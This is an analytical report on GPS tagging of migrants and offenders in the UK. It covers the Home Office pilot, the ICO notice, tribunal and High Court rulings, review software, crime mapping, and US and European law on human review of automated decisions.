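In June 2022 the Home Office began a pilot with asylum seekers who had arrived by what it called "unnecessary and dangerous routes", such as small boats. It planned to tag up to 600 people and compare them with 600 without tags to find out whether tagging would keep people in contact, reduce absconding and offer an alternative to detention.

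The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, started asking questions that August. It issued its *Enforcement Notice* (2024) on 28 February 2024, two months after the pilot ended. The notice concerns the Home Office's paperwork, mainly the risk assessment that the law requires before such intrusive data collection starts. The Home Office at first believed this assessment was not mandatory. It wrote one anyway and revised it several times, but the Commissioner found that no version met the legal standard.

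One gap was in the Home Office's case that tagging was necessary. It wrote that it had identified no option other than detention for controlling absconding. The Commissioner wanted to know which alternatives it had considered and why it had rejected each one. Without that information, nobody could judge whether a minute-by-minute location record was worth the intrusion.

The Home Office said that it assigned tags "effectively randomly" among people it had assessed as suitable. The Commissioner replied that this did not explain why tagging each participant was necessary and proportionate. Random assignment is good practice in an experiment, but it is hard to defend as a reason for tagging a particular person because it is by design unrelated to that person's risk of absconding.

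The pilot's comparison group also included people whom officials had assessed individually and decided not to tag. If those people were unusually ill or vulnerable, that alone may have made them more or less likely to abscond, which would have biased the comparison. The groups might also have been too small. A trial with 600 people in each group has a good chance of detecting a fall in absconding from 10% to 5%, but it would need about 1,500 in each to detect a fall from 3% to 1.5%.

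Officials deciding whom to tag worked from guidance that listed four exemptions:

- people under 18
- people released from detention under mental health law who remained under supervision
- women who were at least 18 weeks pregnant or had recently given birth
- residents of Scotland or Northern Ireland

The guidance also told officials to consider practical problems and human rights, including evidence of torture or of serious harm to health. The Home Office argued that it therefore had no presumption in favour of tagging. The Commissioner disagreed, because the guidance treated a tag as the normal outcome and gave officials little help in recognising when tagging would be wrong. The only example it gave of tagging being impractical was a home with poor GPS reception and no electricity.

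The approval rules also favoured tagging. In an ordinary case, an official could tag someone without extra approval, but needed a more senior colleague to sign off a decision not to tag for a reason outside the guidance. Tagging someone despite evidence such as an accepted torture claim needed approval from a still more senior official, which offered some protection.

### Who could look at the location record

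The Home Office's rules allowed staff to request trail data for four reasons:

- to decide how to respond to a breach of bail conditions
- to find someone who had lost contact
- to check a person's claim that deportation would violate their right to private or family life
- to answer a request from a law enforcement agency

The last two were unrelated to the pilot's purpose. The third could lead to a device meant for keeping in touch with people being used as a source of evidence against them.

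The Home Office told the Commissioner that staff had accessed trail data 62 times for the pilot. In 56 cases they did so because strap tampering had left the tag inoperable. The other six involved less serious breaches, such as a flat battery. These numbers suggest that staff did not browse people's movements freely. Once a wearer has disabled the tag, the trail data can show only where the person went before then.

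The 62 requests were not necessarily all justified. A member of staff had to check that each one was "necessary, justified and proportionate", but the guidance did not explain how. It did not suggest phoning the wearer first about a minor breach or asking for only a few hours of data. Without such guidance, a reviewer can easily approve a request because someone has filled in the form correctly.

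The Home Office also maintained that it would not use the data to infer anything sensitive. The Commissioner pointed out that a tag can reveal sensitive information anyway. For instance, weekly visits to a religious building on the day of worship reveal the wearer's religion to anyone who compares the location record with a map.

The notice gave the Home Office 28 days to supply better rules for access to the data, a clear privacy notice and a plan for getting that privacy notice to everyone whose data it still held, including people with limited English. The Commissioner did not order the Home Office to delete the data, and accepted that keeping the data for six years after a claim closed might be appropriate if the Home Office could justify the period. He imposed no fine and expressed no view on whether the pilot otherwise complied with data protection law. The ICO (2024) also issued a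 formal warning about any future tagging that relied on the same documents.

### Mark Nelson

The harm that poor reviews do to people is clearer in the case of Mark Nelson, a car mechanic and father of five. He came to Britain from Jamaica in 2000 and received a four-year sentence in 2017 for drug and harassment offences. The Home Office ordered his deportation. From August 2019 he was on immigration bail, with conditions that included weekly reporting. In May 2022 the Home Office detained him again and tried to deport him, but had to cancel the removal because his appeal was still open. A tribunal granted him bail, this time with a GPS tag.

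Six weeks later his solicitors complained that the tag was too tight and needed charging every four to five hours. Under Home Office policy, either this complaint or the three-month deadline in August should have led to a review. Officials carried one out on 10 October. By then they had a psychiatrist's report saying that the tag had caused severe anxiety, and a probation assessment that rated his risk of reoffending as low and raised no concerns about absconding. They kept the tag on. The Home Office later conceded that this review was unlawful, particularly because of how officials had dealt with the psychiatric evidence.

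In November contractors fitted a new tag without charging it enough, and its battery ran out within an hour. According to the tribunal's judgment, the tag then made contact on only 11 of 197 days, although the dates given, 23 November to 11 May, span only 169. A manager at the contractor mentioned poor signal around Nelson's home, the same problem that led to Cody McCormick being jailed in Wisconsin. The Home Office investigated and found no fault with the tag, but agreed that the tribunal could decide the case on the basis that the tag had not been working and that Nelson was not to blame.

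By then Nelson had started legal proceedings, which made officials more hesitant to act. On 5 February someone noted in a spreadsheet of breaches that staff should do nothing because the legal team was dealing with the matter. Nothing seems to have happened until 21 April, when an official carried out another review and repeated the legal error from October. Nelson received a working tag in May. At the next review, in July, the Home Office took account of a second psychiatrist's report and again kept the tag on. This was more than a year after the solicitors' first complaint.

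When the tribunal heard the case in November 2023, Nelson had worn a tag for 18 months and the Home Office had never found him in breach, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Upper Tribunal gives judgment in first challenge to Home Office policy*. The judges ruled in March 2024 that GPS tagging was lawful in principle, but that regular reviews were essential to its lawfulness. While officials failed to carry out reviews or did so incompetently, the tag was not "in accordance with the law". A later review that reached a lawful conclusion could not repair the earlier failure, though it could affect the person's remedy.

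### ADL and three others

In May 2024 the High Court ruled on the cases of four more people. Three had criminal convictions, two of whom were significantly vulnerable. The fourth was an asylum seeker who had survived torture and trafficking. One of the four had been tagged for nearly two years, according to Landmark Chambers.

EIN's *High Court finds Home Office’s electronic monitoring of migrants on immigration bail* (2024) reports that Mr Justice Lavender found three kinds of unlawful conduct. The Home Office had tagged two claimants without considering whether a tag would be impractical or breach their rights. It had ignored arguments made for one of them, known as ADL. It had also rejected arguments from ADL and another claimant without giving reasons.

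The first finding went against the Home Office because it had to show that somebody had considered the exceptions, and it could not. An official may have considered them without writing anything down, but a tagged person cannot challenge reasoning that nobody recorded.

The judge would also have found that quarterly reviews were unlawfully late in three of the cases if those claims had been brought in time. Privacy International, quoted by EIN, described the late reviews as an outright finding, which goes further than the judge's summary. The group also reported that the court found tags had stayed on longer than necessary in two cases. Duncan Lewis' *High Court Finds Widespread Unlawfulness in Government’s Electronic Tagging Regime* (2024), a statement by the claimants' solicitors, calls the unlawfulness "widespread", which is more than four individual cases can show. Neither court struck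 down the scheme, and the Home Office could continue to tag people if it followed its own rules.

### Is one person's tag justified?

British courts use five questions from an earlier case, *Razgar*, to decide whether a measure violates someone's right to private and family life. The table applies them to Nelson.

| Question | Nelson's tag |
|---|---|
| Does it interfere with private or family life? | Yes |
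| Is the interference serious enough for the right to apply? | Yes |
| Is it in accordance with the law? | In principle, but not while officials failed to carry out lawful reviews |
| Does it serve a legitimate aim? | Yes, the enforcement of immigration control |
| Is it proportionate to that aim? | It depends on the balance at the time |

On the last question, which is the hardest, the tribunal gave significant weight to prompt and effective immigration enforcement, the risk of absconding and the possibility that Nelson's appeal would soon end. The end of his appeal matters because someone who has lost a final appeal has more reason to abscond. His low risk of reoffending, the probation service's view and his health weighed against the tag.

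The case for a tag depends on how much it reduces the risk compared with a milder condition, such as the weekly reporting that Nelson had before. Suppose that 3% of a group would abscond while reporting weekly and that tags would halve that. The Home Office would then have to tag about 67 people to stop one from absconding. If 30% would abscond while reporting weekly, it would have to tag only about seven. A judge might reasonably accept tagging in the second case but not in the first.

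The tribunal held that making someone wear a tag that does not work for a long time may be unjustified, because such a tag prevents very little. The Home Office's slow response also weakens its case, because it would presumably have tried harder to find out why Nelson's tag was not working if it had thought he was likely to disappear.

Whether tagging is right for someone can change within months, as an illness develops, an appeal ends or a tag fails. The review is the only routine occasion when an official has to check for such changes. An immigration tag has no fixed end date, unlike a court-ordered curfew.

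### The review tool

Software called the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool supports these reviews. According to Computer Weekly, whose account is based on a complaint by Privacy International, the tool produces an automated "harm score" that determines the minimum time a person will stay on an ankle tag, and recommends whether the person should keep the tag or move to a hand-held device.

The Home Office's *Gathering Information for EM Review Tool* (2025) shows how staff collect some of the information they enter into the tool. They copy the person's name from a work list and search for it in the latest emailed spreadsheet of active orders, which shows what kind of monitoring the person is under. They also look up when the device last made contact. The instructions advise them to keep all this in a separate document before entering it.

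Under the instructions, staff delete the middle name before searching and try a reference number only if the name doesn't work, so they could confuse two people with the same first name and surname. The tool would then produce a plausible recommendation from the wrong row, and an official who checked only the recommendation would not notice. Searching by reference number first would remove most of this risk.

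The date of last contact could help or harm the wearer. In Nelson's case, a careful reviewer would have seen from it that the tag had not worked for months. But officials can also take a long gap in contact for disobedience, as they did in Wisconsin.

A minimum period is harder to reconcile with the law. If the tool sets a minimum of 12 months, officials must still review the tag after three, six and nine months, and decide each time whether it has become impractical or breaches the person's rights. If they treat the minimum as binding, they have decided all three reviews in advance. A harm score that depends mainly on a past conviction also stays the same when a psychiatrist's report arrives or a tag stops working.

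It is unclear what an official has to do to reject the tool's recommendation, or whether accepting it requires written reasons. If only a rejection needs an explanation, officials have the same incentive to agree as Spanish police may have with VioGén. Requiring reasons for either decision would also create the kind of record the Home Office lacked in the High Court. *Constantly on edge* had already called for "meaningful involvement of a human decision-maker" in these reviews.

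Home Office staff used the tool for more than 1,700 reviews in 80 days, or about 21 a day, according to Home Office figures reported by Computer Weekly. If as many people were on devices then as in March 2026, roughly 3,800 quarterly reviews would have been due in that time. Officials may have done the others without the tool or done them late, or there may have been fewer people to review. A tool that helps officials finish reviews on time would address lateness, one of the failures the courts found. But the courts also faulted officials for misjudging medical evidence and giving no reasons, and faster reviews could make both problems worse.

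### Evidence for and against

The government's argument for tagging is strongest for people near the end of their case. A tag can show where to find someone the Home Office is about to remove, and a strap alert can quickly show that someone has fled. Tagging is also less severe than detention, but that matters only if the person would otherwise be detained. Nelson had already spent nearly three years on bail with weekly reporting.

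There is little evidence that tagging achieves its aims. The Home Office extended its 12-month pilot by six months because it lacked enough evidence that tags helped maintain contact with asylum seekers, according to Computer Weekly. The evaluation that linked tags to less reoffending among people serving community sentences is of limited use here because it measured new crimes, not lost contact.

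Evidence of harm is also incomplete. Two psychiatrists examined Nelson. The one hired by his solicitors diagnosed severe depression, anxiety and symptoms of trauma, and blamed the tag for them. The one hired by the Home Office diagnosed a relatively minor adjustment disorder and expected Nelson to adapt. Nelson's condition may have changed in the nearly 11 months between the examinations, but each psychiatrist's conclusion also suited the side that had hired him. Public Law Project (2022) drew on clinicians' assessments and interviews with 19 people on tags, all former clients of a charity that helps immigration detainees. Studying such a group can reveal kinds of harm that officials have overlooked, but not how common they are.

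Keeping the tag charged is a legal risk as well as a physical burden. The law forbids wearers from doing anything that might stop the device working, and Privacy International warns that a flat battery can lead to prosecution. Someone like Nelson, whose first tag needed charging every few hours, could have to plan each day around access to a power socket to avoid a breach.

The National Audit Office's 2026 report does not assess immigration tagging, but the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee looked at it in a report on electronic monitoring, after taking evidence from Privacy International and others. Privacy International's response, *UK Justice and Home Affairs Committee publishes report on electronic monitoring*, welcomed the inquiry and called immigration tagging "largely ineffective". The pilot does not prove that tagging is ineffective, because weak evidence of a benefit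 does not show that there is none. But the Home Office has to justify each tag, and its officials have no reliable estimate of how many people would abscond if they only had to report every week, which is the most important number in the decision.

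## Tagging by default and the use of location data to investigate crime

The Home Office must tag people facing deportation unless an exception applies, and ministers have adopted a similar default for people leaving prison in England and Wales. They are also extending a scheme in which police check the movements of tagged burglars and thieves against unsolved crimes. Both changes risk function creep, the use of a system or its data for people or purposes beyond those that first justified it.

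### The presumption of tagging on release

Parliament passed the Sentencing Act in January 2026 to relieve prison overcrowding. Under release rules planned for that September, many prisoners leave prison after a third of their sentence instead of after 40% or half of it, unless they have behaved badly. According to the National Audit Office, probation staff then presume the person will wear a tag until 40% of the sentence has passed. People convicted of more serious sexual or violent offences leave after half their sentence and wear a tag until 67% of it has passed.

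Under the usual rule, someone sentenced to three years spends a year in prison and about ten weeks on a tag. The ministry exempts people who would wear a tag for less than 30 days, which under that rule means anyone sentenced to less than about 15 months. It also exempts people for whom a tag is unsuitable, for example because they are homeless.

In September 2025 the ministry estimated that the Act and related changes would lead to as many as 22,000 more people being tagged each year from 2027. About 13,000 of them would be leaving prison, 8,000 on court bail and 1,000 serving community orders. The number wearing a tag at any one time should rise by much less. If the 13,000 prison leavers wore one for ten weeks each, they would add about 2,500 to that number.

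The government has allocated up to £175 million for this growth between 2026 and 2029. Of that, £105 million is for the effects of the Act, £25 million for digital tools, £23 million for other growth in tagging and £22 million for supervising the highest-risk people. Police chiefs expect the changes to cost forces about £20 million a year, and forces have received no extra money for this.

A presumption in favour of tagging changes the outcome when an officer has no reason to decide either way. For example, a man might leave prison with a home, a job and no sign that he will break his conditions. He would not be tagged if his officer had to show that a tag was needed, but under the presumption he is tagged unless the officer is willing to call a tag "unsuitable" merely because it is unnecessary.

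The presumption protects against some mistakes. An officer who has not checked a man's history of domestic abuse might see no need for a tag, but the man would still be tagged by default. However, the presumption also means that more low-risk people wear tags, so a larger share of alerts will be false, for the reason given in the first section.

The Ministry of Justice's *Government announces plans to tag thousands of extra offenders* quotes Lord Timpson, the prisons minister, as saying that "the most dangerous offenders will now be watched more closely than ever before". The presumption of tagging promised in the same announcement covers all prison leavers, so it does not single out the most dangerous. Probation staff are supposed to focus on them separately, by spending less time on lower-risk people.

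Pia Sinha, who runs the charity Prison Reform Trust, fears that the presumption will work against this aim. She told The Justice Gap, a legal news site, that it could burden frontline officers and lead to more breaches and recalls, putting "more, not less, pressure on prisons". After the auditors reported in July, she warned in the trust's *PRT comment* (2026) that technology could not replace skilled staff and services that help people move away from crime.

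It is not yet clear how many prison leavers are being tagged. Lithgow, Taylor and Wilkinson report in *‘Reoffending off the charts’, say Tories as early release scheme continues* that the shadow justice secretary, Nick Timothy, told the Commons that most prisoners were not being tagged before release. Jake Richards, a justice minister, gave no figure and said the next release data would come out in January. Only six prisons were then fitting tags before release, and Serco fitted the rest afterwards, so Timothy may be right even if most prisoners were eventually tagged. In November the Ministry of Justice's *Thousands more tags to be fitted in prison in major expansion* announced that 83 prisons would be fitting tags before release by the end of March. Two London magistrates' courts are also running a three-month trial of fitting tags before people leave.

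### Alerts when an offender approaches a victim

The government is spending £5 million on a pilot of proximity alerts for victims of domestic abuse and stalking. The system would link the offender's GPS tag to a device the victim carries and raise an alert when the offender came within a set distance of the victim, wherever the victim was, whereas an ordinary exclusion zone surrounds a fixed address. Victims would have to consent, according to Clinks, a network of charities that work in criminal justice. Spain, the Netherlands and Australia already use the technology to different extents.

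The distance is hard to choose. At 500 metres, a man on foot is about six minutes away, but a man driving at 50 kilometres an hour is only 36 seconds away. If his tag reports once a minute, he could arrive before the alert does. Five kilometres would give six minutes' warning of the car, but in a town the two of them might spend most days that close together, which would set off constant alerts.

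False alerts in this scheme would also frighten the victim, as Denver's early GPS alerts did. If staff phone the offender and tell him to leave the area, they may reveal where she is. Clinks asked how staff would manage the alerts and how victims would experience them, and wanted organisations that support survivors to help design the pilot.

Claire Waxman, the Victims' Commissioner, welcomed the investment in probation but said that without quick enforcement after a breach, victims would have a false sense of security. The existing breach process is too slow for this, because details can take two days to reach an official. In Seville, a rapid response to a tracking signal allowed police to carry out a rescue.

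The ministry also points to its existing scheme for tagging domestic abusers after prison. In that scheme, 83% of probation staff said the tags gave victims peace of mind, but this is staff's opinion of how victims feel. The ministry has not yet finished evaluating whether the scheme reduces abuse.

### Does tagging reduce reoffending?

Alex Norris, the justice secretary, says that tagging "has been proven to significantly reduce the chances of reoffending". The Ministry of Justice cites relative reductions of about 20% for GPS tags and curfew tags. In absolute terms, its evaluation found a difference of 11 percentage points for curfew tags on community orders, between 51% and 40%.

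The GPS figure comes from Sinclair and McAlonan's (2025) *Impact Evaluation of the Acquisitive Crime Electronic Monitoring Project*. The two ministry analysts studied people who left prison after sentences of at least 12 months for certain thefts, burglaries and robberies. In 19 police areas, these people had to wear a GPS tag for up to a year. Because the tags were not assigned at random, the analysts matched tagged people to similar people released in areas without the requirement.

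| Within a year of release | Tagged | Not tagged |
|---|---|---|
| Committed a proven reoffence | 26.2% | 33.2% |
| Proven reoffences per person | 0.69 | 1.04 |
| Recalled to prison | 62.6% | 62.0% |
| Formal warnings per person | 0.57 | 0.59 |

The first two rows compare 500 tagged men with 1,208 others. The last two come from a separate match of 626 people in each group, whom the researchers followed for a year or until their sentence ended. The seven-percentage-point fall in reoffending means one fewer reoffender for every 14 men tagged. The margin of error runs from two points to 12, or from one fewer reoffender for every 50 men tagged to one fewer for every eight.

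The tags may look more effective than they are because the researchers left out men whose tag order began more than 14 days after release. Homelessness was an important reason for such delays, but the same rule could not remove homeless men from the untagged group, who had no tag date. Unless the matching fully allowed for housing, the tagged group would have contained fewer homeless men, who probably reoffend more.

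Still, this is fairly good evidence that GPS tags can deter thieves. Sinclair and McAlonan concluded that the tag acted as a partial barrier to particular crimes but did not change behaviour more generally, since recalls and warnings stayed the same. This gives little support so far to Sinha's fear of more recalls. But about 62% of this group went back to prison with or without a tag, so the result may not hold for low-risk people who would otherwise have few conditions to break.

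The study is weaker evidence about the presumption as a whole, which covers people convicted of many other offences, often for only a few weeks. The National Audit Office found that the ministry still did not know which groups benefit most or whether the effect lasts after the tag comes off. The ministry therefore has no good basis for deciding whom to tag first if it runs short of staff or equipment, and it lacks a full count of costs and benefits. Probation staff spent an estimated 140,000 hours on about 3,360 tag orders in the GPS scheme, or roughly 42 hours per order, mostly checking location data.

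### Replacing prison or adding surveillance

The best argument for more tagging is that it can replace imprisonment, which is far more restrictive. The Criminal Justice Joint Inspectorates report that the justice system increasingly relies on tagging for this purpose. A tagged person can live at home and keep a job, and monitoring costs about £4,900 a year.

Research abroad offers this argument some support. Sinclair and McAlonan cite a 2020 review by Belur and colleagues that pooled 18 studies of tagging. It used odds ratios, where a figure above 1 favours the tag. The result was 1.41 (range 1.08 to 1.85) when tags were an alternative to prison and 1.46 (range 0.83 to 2.56) when people wore them after release. Only the first was statistically significant, but the two estimates are nearly the same. The evidence on tagging after release was therefore weaker, but the review does not show that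 tags work better in place of prison.

Under the new release rules, a tag usually covers the weeks between a third and 40% of the sentence, which many of these people would previously have spent in prison. The tag therefore appears to replace time in prison, although the prisons were full and ministers might have had to release the same people even without tags. Whether the tag made their release possible depends on what Parliament and the public would have accepted. LBC's *Thousands more offenders to be tagged before leaving prison* reports Timothy's view that tagging has its place but "is no substitute for a prison system that works".

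The bail changes are more likely to add surveillance. Courts could previously tag a defendant on bail only to avoid remanding them in custody. The Act removed this restriction, so judges can now tag people they would previously have released without a tag. As in Cook County, tagging may appeal to judges who are uneasy about releasing a defendant without one.

The number of tags cannot reveal which is happening. In this invented example, two courts each tag 100 more defendants a month.

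| Change per month | Court A | Court B |
|---|---|---|
| More defendants tagged | 100 | 100 |
| Fewer remanded at the first hearing | 70 | 5 |
| More remanded later for breaking tag conditions | 10 | 10 |
| Overall change in people sent to custody | 60 fewer | 5 more |

Court A mostly uses tags in place of custody. Court B tags people it would have released anyway, then locks up some of them for breaches that nobody would otherwise have detected, so it sends more people to custody than before.

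To tell the two apart, the ministry would need to compare courts that expanded tagging early with similar courts that expanded it later, and count days in custody as well as tags. It expects about 4,200 more bail breaches a year to end in custody, partly because of the extra tags and partly because more people will be on bail. For prison leavers, it could apply the presumption to a random half of low-risk cases, leave the rest to an officer's judgement, and compare the two groups' reoffending and days back in prison.

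### How crime mapping works

The second expansion is in how officials use the data. Burglars and thieves in the GPS scheme wear tags partly so that police can compare their movements with crimes. The scheme began in six police areas in April 2021 and reached 19 that September. In October 2022 the ministry lowered the minimum sentence for inclusion from 12 months to 90 days. It plans to offer the comparison tool to all 43 forces in England and Wales by the end of this Parliament.

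The process starts when a police force sends the ministry the place and estimated time of a burglary, robbery, vehicle theft or similar crime. Software searches the scheme's location records for anyone whose tag recorded two consecutive positions within 100 metres. The search can cover up to 12 hours, for example when someone finds their car broken into in the morning, and the software adds ten minutes. Ministry staff check any match and report the good ones to the police, who decide whether the person is a suspect, a possible witness or irrelevant. (The ministry calls these reports "proximity alerts" too, although they have nothing to do with the planned alerts for victims.)

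A tagged person can match a crime by walking past the scene. Walking the 200 metres across a circle with a 100-metre radius takes about two and a half minutes, so a tag that records a position every minute will usually record at least two inside the circle. Someone who lives 80 metres from a shopping street could match every theft there that happened while he was at home.

Suppose someone steals from a van parked near a busy high street at some point in a ten-hour working day. Thirty people on the scheme live in the town, and each has a 5% chance of spending a couple of minutes near the van during those hours, because the bus station and job centre are close by. The software will produce 1.5 chance matches on average. If a tagged person commits two in every 100 such thefts, the results for 100 thefts look like this:

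| Time of the theft | Chance matches | Matches with the thief | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some time in a ten-hour day | 150 | 2 | 1% |
| Within ten minutes at night | 3 | 2 | 40% |

In the second row, each person's assumed chance of being nearby falls to 0.1%. The tags are equally accurate in both rows, but fewer innocent people had a reason to be there in the second.

A careful officer can often tell a passer-by from a likely suspect by looking at the whole route. A man who walked straight past the van on his way to the bus, as he does every weekday, is a much weaker suspect than one who had never been to the street before, stopped beside the van for six minutes and then went to a pawnshop. Even then, the tag only shows that the second man was near the van, and the police still need evidence that he took something.

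### What crime mapping has achieved

By the end of 2024, police had submitted about 1.2 million crimes.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Crimes searched | 1,204,761 |
| Automated matches | 68,474 |
| Reports sent to police | 31,963 |
| Charges or court summonses | 237 |
| Convictions | 163 |

Sinclair and McAlonan write that fewer than 1% of searches led to a report, but their own counts give about 2.7%. Fewer than 1% of the reports led to a charge. Police often can't prove who committed a theft even when they have a good suspect, so the reports that didn't lead to a charge did not necessarily name innocent people.

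The ministry assumes that an officer spends 20 minutes on each report, which works out to about 65 hours of police time per conviction. Some of these convictions would have happened anyway on other evidence. The ministry also found that forces had credited the scheme with some prosecutions of people who were not on it.

Police officers nevertheless tend to like the scheme, partly because it helps them to rule people out. A record that places a known burglar across town at the time of a break-in can save him from arrest. Sinclair and McAlonan compared trends in police areas with and without the scheme, and estimated that there had been roughly 16,000 fewer arrests for theft and robbery by March 2024. That number is hard to believe, because it would mean nearly five avoided arrests for each of the 3,360 tag orders, and because the comparison starts in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted both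 crime and policing. The benefit to people whom the data clears is probably real but much smaller.

Crime mapping was part of this scheme from the start, so using it on convicted burglars is not in itself function creep. Police requests for a particular person's location history come closer, because they can be made in connection with any crime. Police made 607 such requests about people on the scheme in 2023 and 2024, and the ministry accepted 462. The most common recorded reason for refusal was that no data existed for the period, followed by requests that were too broad or had technical defects such as a missing signature. Clinks has asked for clear safeguards on how police use and interpret the data as the scheme grows.

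### Two American rulings

American courts have treated fitting a tag and searching its records as separate questions. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. *Grady v. North Carolina* (2015) concerned Torrey Grady, whom the state ordered to wear a GPS tracker for life after he had served his sentences for two sexual offences. The state's courts rejected his objection, partly because the programme was civil and not a punishment.

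The US Supreme Court disagreed in a short unsigned opinion, with no recorded dissent. Three years earlier, it had held that police carried out a search when they put a GPS device on a suspect's car. It now held that a state also carries out a search when it attaches a device to a person's body, without consent, to track their movements. It left the state's courts to decide whether this search was reasonable.

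In 2019 North Carolina's highest court ruled that lifetime tagging was an unreasonable search of people like Grady, who had finished their sentences and were tagged only because they were repeat offenders. One reason was that the state had produced no evidence that the trackers prevented sexual offences. The dissent gave more weight to the protection of children. An evaluation like the ministry's could matter in an American court, because tagging is easier to justify if there is evidence that it prevents crime.

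*Commonwealth v. Johnson*, decided by the highest court in Massachusetts in 2019, concerned the use of location data after it has been collected. Jamie Johnson was wearing a GPS tag as a condition of probation when police began to suspect him of several break-ins. Without a warrant, they had his past locations checked against the break-ins, and the data placed him at one of the houses. He argued that this check was a second search, separate from the fitting of the tag.

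The court accepted that fitting the tag was a search, but found it reasonable because he had a long record and a history of offending on probation. It also held that, once tagged, he could not reasonably expect privacy in location data that police checked only for the times and places of suspected crimes. It distinguished this from using months of data to map his private life.

The rule is sensible for someone like Johnson, whom the court had tagged partly because he might offend again. It is harder to defend for someone tagged for a narrower reason, such as to keep them away from one address. If the first search justifies most later ones, the wearer loses much of the protection that *Grady* seems to offer.

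English crime mapping would satisfy part of the reasoning in *Johnson*, because each search covers only the time and place of a crime. But the English software checks everyone on the scheme against each crime, whereas the Massachusetts police began with a suspect, so a coincidental match is much more likely in England. In the high street example, a single suspect has a 5% chance of matching by accident, but among 30 people the chance of at least one accidental match is 79%. An officer who receives only the name that matched may take it for strong evidence, so the report should also state how many people the software checked and how often the person who matched is near that street on an ordinary day.

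Massachusetts has since limited the use of location data according to the purpose of the tag. In *Commonwealth v. Norman* (2020), the same court excluded location data that linked a man on pretrial release to a robbery. State law allowed release conditions to bring defendants back to court and protect the judicial process, not to investigate new crimes. In England and Wales, about a third of tagged people are on court bail. Adding them to the crime-mapping searches would need no new tags, but it would make people awaiting trial for one offence routine subjects of inquiry into others.

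## What the law requires of the human reviewer

The American rulings restrict what officials may do with location data. European rules deal more with who makes the decision, and some describe what that person must know and be able to do. The European rules overlap awkwardly because they were written for different subjects, such as personal data, AI systems or the probation service, so a curfew alert can fall under one set of rules and outside another.

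### The Council of Europe's recommendation

The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2024)5 of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2024) is the text closest to the subject. It covers the use of AI by prison and probation services. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and its 46 member states include Britain, the Netherlands and Spain.

The recommendation allows software to raise automatic alerts when someone breaks a condition, provided this improves monitoring and decisions. Final responsibility stays with professionals. Services should use risk assessments only to manage risk, and a designated professional should make any decision that follows from one. When a decision based on the technology affects people's human rights, they should have access to human review and an effective way to complain.

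The recommendation also limits how far monitoring should go. It says services should use AI in electronic monitoring "only when strictly necessary" and under regular human control. They should collect only the personal data that a task strictly needs, and process it further only for the original purpose. Technology should not replace regular face-to-face contact between staff and offenders. The recommendation values this contact because it helps people to change, but meeting regularly can also reveal errors. An officer who sees someone every week is likely to hear about a new late shift or a flat with no mobile reception.

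A draft of the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to Recommendation CM/Rec(2024)XX of the Committee of Ministers* (2024) calls for a right to human review of decisions "taken or informed by" AI, and for meaningful information about the part AI played. The word "informed" would cover the decision of a Dutch officer who read the OxRec score and then wrote a separate judgement. The draft also says services should revise risk assessments as a person's life changes, but a minimum tagging period based on an old conviction would not reflect such changes. It warns that simpler systems should not lead to more electronic monitoring than necessary, which is hard to reconcile with tagging prison leavers by default.

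The recommendation is not binding. Governments are only meant to "be guided" by its rules, and a person whom police jail over a lost signal cannot sue a government for ignoring them. Judges can, however, cite such texts when they interpret binding law. Wahl (2024), in *Council of Europe Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence in Prisons and Probation*, contrasts the recommendation with the Council's Framework Convention on AI, a legally binding treaty that opened for signature a month earlier. The treaty is more general and binds only states that ratify it.

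### When a score counts as the decision

The EU's 2016 Law Enforcement Directive is binding on member states but narrower. It governs how police, prosecutors and the bodies that carry out sentences handle personal data. Article 11 requires member states to prohibit decisions based *solely* on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. A state can make exceptions by law, but that law must include safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention. The article also bans profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health.

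Whether Article 11 applies depends largely on the word "solely". It would plainly apply if software detected a missed curfew and issued an arrest warrant by itself. But if an official signed the same warrant after looking at the screen for two seconds, the agency could argue that a human had decided.

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a similar argument in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused an applicant a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked how the agency had calculated the score, but SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, treating the weights as a trade secret. It argued that it had merely produced a number and that the bank had made the decision.

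The court disagreed and held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation of the score, because the bank could not give one and SCHUFA would not have to.

The ruling interpreted Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers ordinary uses of personal data such as lending. The wording of Article 11 is similar, so a court could reason the same way about a probation service, but the ruling doesn't settle the point. The cases also differ in practice because SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, whereas the Dutch probation service both calculated and used OxRec, so it could not claim that somebody else held the formula.

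It is also unclear how strongly an official has to rely on a score. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. A lawyer using the SCHUFA reasoning against the Spanish police could cite VioGén's similarly high 95% agreement rate, but would also need evidence of what officers decide when they have not seen the score.

Even a successful argument might not stop a service from using a score. The service would, however, need a law authorising the automated decision and would have to give the person a real opportunity to have a human review it.

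### The EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act regulates the system as well as the decision. Since February 2025 it has banned using AI to predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime. The ban does not apply to software that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime.

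The Act classes two kinds of tools as "high-risk", which means they are legal but subject to extra duties: those that estimate the risk of reoffending without relying solely on profiling, and those that estimate someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime. The category covers tools used by or for law enforcement authorities, which under the Act include bodies that carry out criminal penalties. OxRec and VioGén therefore both look like candidates, if they are AI systems. A curfew alert is a much weaker candidate because it reports a possible breach and predicts nothing. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May 2026, include examples intended to help suppliers and users decide whether a tool is high-risk.

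The Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, who uses it. Article 14 is mainly addressed to the provider. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition that includes this year's amendments, the provider must supply the system in such a way that the people overseeing it can, as appropriate:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
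- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. One person is enough to review a risk score. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, and national or EU law can waive that requirement for law enforcement.

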